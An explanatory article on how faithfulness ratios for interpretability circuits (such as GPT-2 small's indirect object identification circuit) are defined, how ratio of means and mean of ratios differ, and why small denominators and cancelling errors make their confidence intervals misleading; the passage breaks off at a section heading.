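# Confidence intervals for ratio-based faithfulness metrics in interpretability

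## How faithfulness is measured as a ratio

A faithfulness ratio scores an explanation of a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often explain one behaviour of a language model by pointing to a small set of its internal parts. To test the explanation, they run the model with only those parts working normally, measure how strongly the behaviour still appears, and divide by its strength in the whole model. A ratio near 1 means the chosen parts reproduce the behaviour almost fully. Because the ratio is calculated from a limited number of prompts, other prompts would have given a somewhat different result. A confidence interval is a range around the ratio that indicates how large this difference is likely to be.

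### From a prompt to a circuit

The most studied example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", an English speaker would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one word position to another.

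The model computes a raw score, the logit, for every word in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable word. The logit difference on this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the right name has the higher logit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of them.

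They then looked for the parts of the model that perform the task. In a graph of the model M, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, a circuit is "a subgraph of M responsible for some behavior". Their circuit for IOI has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others direct attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

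Testing such a claim means switching off everything outside the circuit. This is done by ablation, which replaces an internal activation (the numbers that a component passes on) with another value to remove the information it carries. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and they objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of the network may rely on the activation's usual average level. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the activation's average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts have the same sentence templates but three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example for the flowers prompt: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over many such sentences keeps what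 they have in common, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about who did what.

The other common replacement comes from a single run on an altered prompt. The original prompt is called clean and the altered one corrupted. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts an IOI prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". The prompt then no longer indicates that "Mary" is the answer, and the model assigns "Mary" and "John" about equal probability.

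### Two formulas

The IOI paper did not define faithfulness as a ratio. Its criterion "asks that C has similar performance to the full model M", where C is the circuit, and Wang and colleagues measured the similarity by a subtraction, |F(M) − F(C)|, with F standing for the average logit difference. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56. They restated this as the circuit achieving 87% of the model's performance (a figure they gave without an interval), and the restatement is what caught on. Write X for the circuit's logit difference and Y for the full model's:

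faithfulness = X / Y

Miller and colleagues call this the logit difference recovered. Wang and colleagues averaged X and Y over the prompts before dividing. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gives a different number.

Hanna and colleagues work with edges, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. A circuit is faithful, in their definition, if "we can corrupt all model edges outside the circuit" and the model still performs the task as before. In the test, each edge outside the circuit delivers the activation from the corrupted run, while each edge inside it delivers whatever its sending component computes in the current run. If every edge belongs to the circuit, the result is an ordinary run on the clean prompt. If none does, it is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. That second extreme supplies a natural floor, the empty-circuit baseline. Their study covered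 six tasks, some scored by logit difference and some by a difference in probabilities, and to compare them they put every score on a common scale by subtracting the floor:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the behaviour score, G the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. This notation follows *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which used the formula with mean ablation and described m(∅) as "prior" performance, meaning what the model can do with information about the task but not the particular input. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose the formula over Wang and colleagues' subtraction because it gives the values 0 and 1 a meaning. They also complained that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc. The formula remains in use, for instance in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery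 for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). Several checks in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) share one normalised faithfulness score.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives what may be the most intuitive interpretation of the ratio. The score changes when the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and faithfulness is the change with only the circuit free to respond divided by the change in the full model. For any one pair of prompts, this is the same quantity as before, because the circuit and the full model start from the same score on the corrupted prompt.

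### The flowers prompt in numbers

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of Y = 4.0 on the flowers prompt, which makes "Mary" about 55 times as probable as "John". Running only the circuit lowers the difference to X = 3.2 (about 25 times as probable), and ablating everything lowers it to B = 0.4 (about 1.5 times as probable). The first formula gives 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.80, and the second gives (3.2 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) ≈ 0.78.

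The two results are close because B is close to zero. Other corruptions move B a long way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, each of which isolates a different part of what the model does. One is to change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The baseline still scores "Mary" against "John", so it is now strongly negative, say −4.0. If the circuit again scored 3.2 (it might not, since the replacement values have changed as well), its faithfulness would be 7.2 / 8.0 = 0.90. Stranger still, a circuit with no preference between the two names, X = 0, would score 0.50. Rearranging the second formula explains this:

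(X − B) / (Y − B) = 1 − (Y − X) / (Y − B)

The circuit falls short of the model by 0.8 under both corruptions, but the denominator is 3.6 under the first and 8.0 under the second. The same shortfall therefore gives scores of 0.78 and 0.90, respectively.

The end points of the scale also differ between the formulas. The readings below assume a positive denominator.

| Score | X / Y | (X − B) / (Y − B) |
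|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | The circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does | The same |
| 1 | The circuit matches the full model | The same |
| 0 | The circuit has no preference between the names | The circuit does no better than the fully ablated model |
| Below 0 | The circuit prefers the wrong name | The circuit does worse than the fully ablated model |

Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Rai and colleagues tested an arithmetic circuit on a task about which object is in which box, and it scored −0.17. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, and got a median well over 100%. A score can exceed 1 because GPT-2 small has heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. Whether this is good depends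 on the purpose of the score, and Mueller and colleagues use a separate metric for each of two purposes. One rewards high performance, and the other penalises any departure from 1. Wu and colleagues likewise report |1 − faithfulness|, which treats 1.3 and 0.7 as equally bad.

### The same ratio elsewhere

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, has its own version of the ratio. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, run the corrupted prompt, restore one component to its clean value, and divide the resulting gain in logit difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) divides by the absolute value of that gap instead, so that a higher score always means a move towards the right answer. However, the untouched model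 then scores −1 on any prompt where the clean logit difference is lower than the corrupted one.

Work on sparse autoencoders also uses this ratio. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few features meant to be interpretable. They are usually tested by replacing the real activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) reports the "loss recovered", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an autoencoder that outputs only zeros. *SAEBench* (2025) defines the same quantity in exactly the baseline-subtracted form. Distant baselines are a problem here too, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that even poor reconstructions score high, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*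 (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) points out. The largest autoencoder in that paper recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### What varies when the network does not

A trained network produces the same logits every time for the same prompt and replacement values, so the uncertainty in a faithfulness ratio comes from the data researchers feed in.

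Researchers first draw the prompts. Wang and colleagues generate theirs from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and both X and Y change from one prompt to the next. Wu and colleagues call the resulting spread in scores sample-wise variance. A clean prompt also has many possible corrupted partners. In the IOI data, the three unrelated names come from a separate random draw, and a different draw would put different activations outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues remove this source of variation by fixing each prompt's partner in their benchmark, though the scores are then specific to that pairing.

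Mean ablation also depends on another sample, the reference prompts used to compute the averages. According to Miller and colleagues, the original IOI evaluation used around seven per template. All test prompts from a template share the same averages, so an error in those averages shifts all their scores together, and adding test prompts does not cancel it. The effect is also partly systematic, since the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily when Miller and colleagues enlarged the reference set.

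The discussion so far treats the circuit as fixed, but researchers usually find the circuit from data too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the circuit itself as an estimate that would differ on another sample.

Sampling variation matters most when a score must meet a threshold. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. A circuit that scores 0.86 on one set of prompts could easily score 0.83 on another.

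### Estimand, standard error, interval, coverage

An estimand is the number a computation is meant to estimate, as distinct from the number it produces. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a model benchmark as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population", so the estimand is the average score over that population. For the IOI circuit, a natural estimand is the faithfulness ratio over every prompt the templates can produce, given a stated ablation and a stated rule for choosing corrupted partners. Changing the set of prompts, the ablation or the rule changes the estimand. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that patching results in general support claims about the model's behaviour only on the prompt distribution used in the experiment.

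The standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if the sampling were repeated many times. For an average over n independent prompts, it equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of n. If logit differences vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard error of 0.2 over 100 prompts and 0.1 over 400. This formula does not cover a faithfulness ratio, which is a quotient of two quantities that vary together because the same prompts produce both.

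A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a procedure designed to contain the estimand at a stated rate. If we drew 1,000 separate samples of prompts and computed a 95% interval from each, about 950 of the intervals would contain the estimand, provided the procedure's assumptions held. The share that actually contains it is the procedure's coverage, which can fall well below 95% when those assumptions fail. Coverage describes the procedure over many samples. Any one interval either contains the estimand or doesn't, so 95% is not the probability that a particular interval contains it. That misreading is very common, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misinterpretations of this kind.

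### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes sampling error. It does not show whether the ratio captures the mechanism inside the model, and using more prompts cannot show that either.

In the IOI paper, for example, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller, "naïve" one that lacks two groups of heads: those that lower the correct name's logit, and the backup heads that take over the copying when the usual copying heads are disabled. The naïve circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their proposed circuit's was 0.46 away, so the naïve circuit is better by faithfulness alone. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both the naïve circuit and the model, the model performed far better because it still had parts that the circuit leaves out. Testing the naïve circuit on more prompts would make its faithfulness estimate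 more precise, but the circuit would still lack those heads.

Rai and colleagues found a different failure when they searched for one circuit on an even mixture of arithmetic and object-in-box prompts. The joint circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the circuits they had found on each task alone. Those separate circuits barely worked on each other's task, and most of the edges in the joint circuit came from one or both of them. The joint circuit's high scores were real, but it combined two mechanisms, and a narrow interval around either score would not have shown this.

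## Ratio of means and mean of ratios

Testing a circuit on a set of prompts gives two numbers for each prompt, the circuit's logit difference X and the full model's logit difference Y. To combine these pairs into one score, a researcher can either divide the mean of X by the mean of Y or compute X/Y for each prompt and average the results.

ratio of means = mean(X) / mean(Y)

mean of ratios = mean(X / Y)

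The per-prompt ratio is X / Y on a single prompt. The ratio of means and the mean of the per-prompt ratios are both called faithfulness, and Wu and colleagues point out that the term's meaning has varied between papers. The two scores have different estimands, so they can disagree however many prompts the researcher uses.

### The covariance identity

Call the per-prompt ratio R, so that X = R × Y on every prompt. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Therefore

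mean(X) = mean(R) × mean(Y) + Cov(R, Y)

Dividing both sides by mean(Y), which must not be zero, gives

ratio of means = mean of ratios + Cov(R, Y) / mean(Y)

*Derivative-Free Estimation of the Score Vector and Observed Information Matrix* (2013), a statistics paper on an unrelated problem, proves the same identity as a lemma. The identity holds exactly in any sample if the covariance is computed by dividing by the number of prompts n rather than n − 1. It also holds in the population if the population means exist.

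The two scores agree when R and Y are uncorrelated, for instance when the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference on every prompt. If the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the model's logit difference is small, the covariance is negative and the mean of ratios is higher. In the opposite case, the ratio of means is higher.

The ratio of means can also be written as a sum over prompts:

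ratio of means = Σ X / Σ Y = Σ (Y / Σ Y) × R

So it is an average of the per-prompt ratios too, but one in which each prompt's weight is its share of the total Y. A prompt with a logit difference of 6 counts three times as much as a prompt with a logit difference of 2. In the mean of ratios they count equally. ("Average" is slightly loose here, because GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of IOI prompts, and those prompts have negative weights.)

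Subtracting an empty-circuit baseline B leaves the algebra unchanged, with X − B replacing X and Y − B replacing Y. The weights are then proportional to Y − B, so the choice of corrupted prompt affects each prompt's weight as well as its score.

### Five prompts

Suppose a circuit gives these results on five prompts.

| Prompt | Y | X | X / Y | Weight in the ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
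| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 35.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 28.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 21.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 14.2% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.7% |

The average of X is 2.4 and the average of Y is 2.82, so the ratio of means is 0.851. The per-prompt ratios add up to 9.3, so the mean of ratios is 1.86. The median ratio is 0.8.

We can check the identity with these numbers. The average of R × Y is the average of X, 2.4. The product of the averages is 1.86 × 2.82 = 5.245, so the covariance is 2.4 − 5.245 = −2.845. Dividing by 2.82 gives −1.009, and 1.86 − 1.009 = 0.851, which equals the ratio of means, 2.4 / 2.82.

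Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the fifth prompt. Without it, the ratio of means would be 0.814 and the mean of ratios 0.825. On that prompt, the full model gives the names almost equal logits, while the circuit gives the correct name a slightly higher one. The circuit's error there is 0.5 logits, half its error on the first prompt, where it still scores 0.8. Yet the fifth prompt contributes 1.2 to the mean of ratios of 1.86.

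### More data and reversed rankings

If a researcher drew a million prompts from a population in which these five were equally common, the ratio of means would settle near 0.851 and the mean of ratios near 1.86, each with a very narrow confidence interval.

Agricultural researchers have the same problem when they compare crop varieties across sites. Qiao, Wood and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Two Common Estimators of the Ratio of the Means*, wanted to estimate the ratio of the two population means. They showed that dividing the sums gets closer to this ratio as the sample grows, but the error in the average of the separate ratios does not shrink. In one of their examples, a new rice variety grown at eight sites in China yielded 106.0% of the control variety by the ratio of means and 108.6% by the mean of ratios. The covariance explains the difference, since the new variety had its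 three biggest advantages at the three sites where the control yielded least.

The choice can also reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose two templates have equally many prompts, and the full model's logit difference is always 2 on the first and 4 on the second. Circuit A recovers 60% of that difference on the first template and 90% on the second, while circuit B recovers 95% and 65%. A then scores higher by the ratio of means (0.80 to 0.75), but B scores higher by the mean of ratios (also 0.80 to 0.75).

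Citation analysts have long disagreed about this choice for a common score that compares the citations a research group receives with the number expected for papers in its fields. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) constructed two groups whose order flips in the same way (1.67 against 1.53 by one method, 1.50 against 1.70 by the other). They favored averaging the ratios. They argued that dividing by the expected number already corrects for each field's citation habits, and that a paper in a heavily cited field should then count no more than any other. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), most researchers now seem to agree, though some have published counterarguments.

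Waltman and colleagues thought it "much too extreme" to say that averaging ratios is always right. The European Union's gross national product per head is its total product divided by its total population. An unweighted average of the national figures would count Malta as heavily as Germany.

Which analogy fits a circuit depends on what Y is. If Y is only a scale that varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to the task, as citation habits vary between fields, then prompts should have equal weights. If Y is an amount of the thing under study, like population, then prompts with more of it should count for more. The second seems closer for logit differences, since Y is the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain, and a prompt with Y near zero shows hardly any of it. But some sentence frames may produce larger logit differences for incidental reasons, so the first reading is not absurd.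 Citation data are also safer to divide, because when the expected number of citations is zero, the actual number must be zero too, whereas a circuit can produce a logit difference clearly different from zero on a prompt where the full model's is zero.

### Both averages on the IOI circuit

In 2024, Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness both as a ratio of means, like the published 87%, and as a mean of per-prompt ratios. The mean of ratios gave "substantially higher percentages" under mean ablation of whole components, much as in the original paper. By the identity, the per-prompt ratio and Y must have been negatively correlated, so the circuit tended to recover a larger share where GPT-2 small's own preference was weaker. A few prompts may account for much of the difference. Some had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and a single prompt at 20,000% among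 1,000 prompts raises the mean by 20 percentage points.

They also split the prompts by name order. With A for the right answer and B for the repeated name, the flowers prompt has the order BABA (John, Mary, John, and then Mary as the answer). Swapping the first two names gives ABBA. Faithfulness was systematically higher on BABA than on ABBA prompts, so a test set with more BABA prompts would have given the same circuit a better score.

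The interquartile range of the scores within the dataset reached 50%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but fails to match it on many individual prompts.

### The case for the ratio of means

Wu and colleagues defend the ratio of means in an appendix to their June 2026 paper. They call it the "inner expectation" form, because the averaging happens inside the fraction, and they call the mean of ratios the "outer expectation". They admit that the outer form looks more reasonable at first, since it is simply an average score, but they give two reasons for preferring the inner form.

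One reason to use the ratio of means is that it matches how automated methods find circuits. These methods score each edge's importance on every prompt, average the scores over the prompts, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Many calculate the scores from gradients. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so averaging the scores ranks the edges exactly as scoring them once on the summed behaviour of all prompts would. This search therefore selects for edges that account for the total Y, and the ratio of means measures the share of that total they recover.

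This is an argument for making the test consistent with the search, but one could change the search instead. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, dividing each prompt's behaviour by its own Y before summing would make the search match the mean of ratios better. The argument also has little bearing on circuits built by hand, such as the one in the IOI paper.

Their other reason is that the circuit should be judged leniently on prompts with little behaviour. Suppose the circuit falls 0.5 short of Y on each of two prompts. If Y is 5 on one and 0.5 on the other, the same shortfall gives per-prompt ratios of 0.9 and 0. In the ratio of means, each shortfall lowers the numerator by the same amount.

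Wu and colleagues support this with measurements on three tasks in two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Prompts with a small Y tended to have the worst relative scores, even though the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on these prompts. Their bad scores are thus largely a result of the division, and a population score can reasonably discount them.

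The discount has a drawback, because the prompts with low weight include those the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's answer with the full model's on each prompt, which involves no division. The hand-built IOI circuit had a baseline-subtracted ratio of means of 0.956 under mean ablation. It chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong. The model's errors are so rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) that they barely affect either average in the ratio.

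Zhang and colleagues compared these errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally weak, to test whether the circuit misses the errors only because a small discrepancy can flip a weak preference. The gap in agreement persisted for every IOI circuit they tried. They then restored some of the attention heads that the hand-built circuit leaves out, each at particular word positions, making 63 additions in all. On fresh prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

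These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' point. A ratio such as 6.0 is large only because its denominator is small, but the mismatch behind it can still be real. Here the mismatch came from parts of the model that the circuit lacks, and their absence would barely affect a ratio of means.

### Errors that cancel

Miller and colleagues object that a circuit may reach a good average faithfulness partly because scores far above 100% on some prompts offset scores below zero on others. They argue that a good circuit's faithfulness should vary little from prompt to prompt.

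Suppose that Y is the same on every prompt, and that the circuit scores 1.4Y on half of the prompts and 0.4Y on the other half. The ratio of means is 0.9, and the mean of ratios is the same because a constant Y has zero covariance with the per-prompt ratio. Neither average shows that the circuit's score is far from the model's on each prompt. The average absolute error, meaning the average distance of the per-prompt ratio from 1, is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. A circuit that scored 0.9Y on every prompt would have the same two averages but an average absolute error of 0.1.

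A confidence interval does not help either. The per-prompt ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, so with 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.005. The 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 0.91, although no prompt has a score in or near that range.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* works through a case in which cancellation hides a false explanation completely. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and then checking whether the average error stays the same. In the example, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The program mistakenly adds 2 to every sum, so it is always off by 2. Now take the false hypothesis that the last entry is irrelevant, and test it by replacing that entry with a random one:

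- Half of the time the new entry equals the old one, and the error remains 2.
- A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0.
- A quarter of the time 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis appears to recover 100% of the program's performance. The post recommends looking at individual samples, which would have exposed the failure. It adds that cancellation is more likely when the original model performs poorly, because the altered version can then more easily do better on some inputs.

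Something similar can happen with circuits in trained models. Zhang and colleagues tested a published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions, a task in which a small transformer must name the function's next argument. Under mean ablation, the circuit's baseline-subtracted ratio of means was an almost perfect 1.017. Yet its answer differed from the model's on 22.9% of the prompts that the model gets right, and on 64.2% of those it gets wrong. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. It found that the IOI circuit fails to match GPT-2 small on a significant fraction of inputs, and argues for reporting worst-case performance as well as the average.

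The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the original description of that method, defends comparing average losses rather than whole distributions of outputs. If noise drives part of a model's behaviour, a test of the full distribution would require an explanation of the noise too. A comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that sometimes the average is what needs explaining, for example when a researcher wants to know why a model does well on a validation set.

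That defence works for claims about averages, but not for the claim that a circuit is how the model arrives at its answer on each prompt. Scores of 1.4 and 0.4 are evidence against that claim, even though their average is close to 1.

### Which question each quantity answers

The table summarizes the per-prompt results in several ways, first for the five prompts and then for the circuit that scores 1.4 and 0.4.

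| Quantity | Question | Five prompts | Half 1.4, half 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | What share of the model's total behaviour does the circuit recover? | 0.851 | 0.9 |
| Mean of ratios | What share does it recover per prompt, if every prompt counts equally? | 1.86 | 0.9 |
| Median per-prompt ratio | What share does it recover on the middle prompt? | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average absolute error of the per-prompt ratio | How far is it from the model on each prompt, relative to that prompt's Y? | 1.14 | 0.5 |
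| Average absolute gap between X and Y, divided by mean(Y) | How far is it from the model in logits, relative to the average behaviour? | 0.22 | 0.5 |

The ratio of means suits questions about a model's overall performance on a task, such as how much of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name remains when only 26 heads work normally. It needs only the average of Y to be well away from zero.

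The mean of ratios suits questions about individual prompts, but it is hard to interpret unless Y is well above zero on every prompt. Qiao and colleagues ran simulations in which X and Y were independent and normally distributed and the ratio of means was exactly 1. The mean of ratios was about 1.01 when the standard deviation of Y was a tenth of its average, and about 1.05 when it was a fifth. At larger standard deviations it soon became erratic, and they recommend using it to estimate the ratio of means only when the standard deviation of Y is less than a fifth of its average. The IOI paper reports an average logit difference of 3.56, which would put the limit at a standard deviation of about 0.7, but this is only a rough guide because X and Y are not independent for a circuit. A researcher who mainly wants each template to count equally can calculate a ratio of means within each template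 and average the results, which avoids dividing by the Y of any single prompt.

The measure in the last row of the table addresses both Wu and colleagues' concern and Miller and colleagues'. Like the ratio of means, it is lenient towards prompts with little behaviour, so the fifth prompt adds only its gap of 0.5 to a total of 3.1. But it takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so the gaps cannot cancel. Wu and colleagues' inner form takes the absolute value only after summing, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still get a perfect score.

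Readers also need to know how much the scores vary across prompts, whichever average a paper reports. The standard error does not measure this variation, because it shrinks as the number of prompts grows while the spread does not. Wu and colleagues consider the variation between prompts largely benign, and for the most extreme scores they are probably right. The interquartile range is a useful measure because it ignores the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so a handful of near-zero denominators cannot produce a range of 50% like the one Miller and colleagues found.

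Breaking the scores down by type of prompt also helps. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the IOI task on average across all prompts, but was involved only in the BABA prompts. An intervention can have the same average effect whether it has a moderate effect on every prompt or a strong effect on half of them and none on the rest. The paper's author also found a worse case with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. The average effect rose smoothly with the strength of the push, while a sizeable fraction of the individual examples moved the opposite way.

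## What small denominators do

A denominator near zero makes faithfulness ratios unreliable in two ways. On a single prompt, the full model may have almost no preference between the two answers, so X / Y can take nearly any value. This distorts the mean of ratios, and collecting more prompts does not fix it. Over a test set, the average of Y may be so small or noisy that its true value could be zero. This makes the ratio of means unreliable, though more prompts usually help.

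### Why the mean of ratios may not exist

Suppose Y has a positive probability density f near zero, and X is about 0.5 in size when Y is near zero. Prompts with Y between 0.05 and 0.1 make up a fraction 0.05f of the population and have ratios between 5 and 10 in size, so they add between 0.25f and 0.5f to the average size of the ratio. Prompts with Y between 0.025 and 0.05 are half as common, but their ratios are twice as large, so they add the same amount. So does the band from 0.0125 to 0.025, and every narrower band after it. There are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite. Prompts with Y just below zero add an infinite total of the opposite sign, and the difference between two infinite totals is undefined, so the ratio has no mean.

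The argument fails if X shrinks along with Y. A circuit that recovers 80% of the logit difference on every prompt has a ratio of 0.8 however small Y becomes. Similarly, when the metric subtracts a baseline B, X − B and Y − B approach zero together if the corrupted prompt is almost the same as the clean one. But if Y is small because strong contributions favoring each name cancel out, X may still be well away from zero, because the circuit may contain more of one contribution than of the other.

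The standard textbook case is the ratio of two normal variables, X/Y. If X and Y are independent and have mean zero and the same spread, their ratio r follows the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1 / (π(1 + r²)). Its median is 0 and half of its values lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 160 is above 100 or below −100. Giles (2015) warns econometricians who divide one regression coefficient by another not to expect the ratio to follow a normal distribution, or even to have a finite mean. Moving the mean of Y away from zero makes extreme ratios rarer, but the ratio still has no finite mean because the density of Y is still positive at zero.

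An average usually becomes more precise with more data because the largest observation grows more slowly than the sample size. Here, the chance that a ratio exceeds some large value t is proportional to 1/t, so ten times as many prompts will typically contain a largest ratio ten times as big. Dividing by the number of prompts then leaves that ratio's influence on the average as large as before. If the ratios follow a Cauchy distribution, the average of a million draws has exactly the same distribution as a single draw.

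On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's logit differences average 3.56, and 0.7% of prompts have a negative value. If the differences were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.45, twice what Qiao and colleagues' rule of thumb allows. If X were again about 0.5 in size wherever Y is near zero, then by this rough calculation one prompt in 740 would have a ratio beyond ±10, and one in 7,400 a ratio beyond ±100 (10,000%). Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent, which is consistent with this estimate.

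Under the same assumptions, the mean of ratios would be within about 0.02 of a central value in half of all large experiments, but more than 0.27 away in one in twenty. Increasing the number of prompts from 100,000 to ten million would not change these figures. Most researchers would see a reasonable-looking average and have no reason to doubt it.

A fixed list of templates and names can produce only finitely many prompts, so the mean ratio over all of them exists if Y is never zero. But this mean can depend heavily on the few prompts with Y closest to zero, which most samples miss. The median is much less sensitive to these prompts. MathPages' *Ratio Populations* points out that when both variables are normal and the denominator is rarely near zero, the median ratio is close to the ratio of the two means. Researchers can also drop prompts with a small Y or cap the ratios, although either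 step changes the estimand.

### Prompt 78

Wu and colleagues studied such prompts, mainly with GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, a task in which the model must continue a phrase with a verb in the right number. The clean prompts have the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", and each has a corrupted version in which the first noun is singular. The behaviour score is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. The denominator is the change in this score from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and Wu and colleagues call |1 − faithfulness| the unfaithfulness.

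Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, with a target of 826 edges, to rule out the possibility that bad scores arise because a shared circuit suits some prompts better than others. Most prompts then had low unfaithfulness, but it reached 20 on prompt 78.

Unfaithfulness on prompt 78 also varied greatly with circuit size, rising from 0.267 at 31 edges to around 80 as the circuit grew. An empty circuit has an unfaithfulness of exactly 1 because it recovers nothing, so some circuits with many more edges did far worse than no circuit at all. Wu and colleagues explain that a single prompt tests the circuit at only one point. A small circuit can match the model's output there by coincidence while computing something quite different elsewhere, so the score of 0.267 is no more trustworthy than the scores near 80.

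Each behaviour score is a difference between two probabilities and lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit's and the model's scores can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 therefore requires a denominator of at most 2 / 80 = 0.025, which means that changing the subject from singular to plural moved the full model's score by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

To test whether this pattern is general, Wu and colleagues measured how the size of each prompt's denominator correlated with two kinds of error, the unfaithfulness and the raw gap between circuit and model before division. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the prompts fall in the same order on both quantities and −1 if the orders are opposite. Because single-prompt scores vary so much, they used each prompt's worst score among all tested circuits of at least a given size. The denominator correlated negatively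 with unfaithfulness and positively with the raw gap. Prompts with weak responses therefore tended to have worse ratios but smaller gaps, which is why Wu and colleagues want them judged leniently.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on every template of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, over a range of circuit sizes. The correlations mostly kept the same direction, with or without the worst-case adjustment, though many were not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to templates on which the circuits already do well on every prompt, leaving little error to explain. Other exceptions include an agreement template with only 11 prompts and a task about completing a range of years, where the gap first rose with the denominator and then fell. To allow for this, they left out the top 30% of each template's range.

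Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling. The search method scores each edge by its contribution to the change in output. Across any set of edges that cuts the network completely in two, these contributions add up to the denominator. On prompts with a small denominator, Wu and colleagues found that the total was spread more evenly over many edges. When the response is stronger, most of the increase comes from the most important edges, and the many minor edges contribute only a little more. A circuit keeps the top edges, so it captures a smaller share of a weak response.

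For example, suppose the top edges contribute 0.40 on a strong prompt and 0.02 on a weak one, and the minor edges contribute 0.05 and 0.03. A circuit made of the top edges recovers 0.40 / 0.45 = 89% of the strong response but only 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% of the weak one. In absolute terms, however, it misses more on the strong prompt (0.05) than on the weak one (0.03), so the example reproduces both correlations.

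### Are the extreme scores benign?

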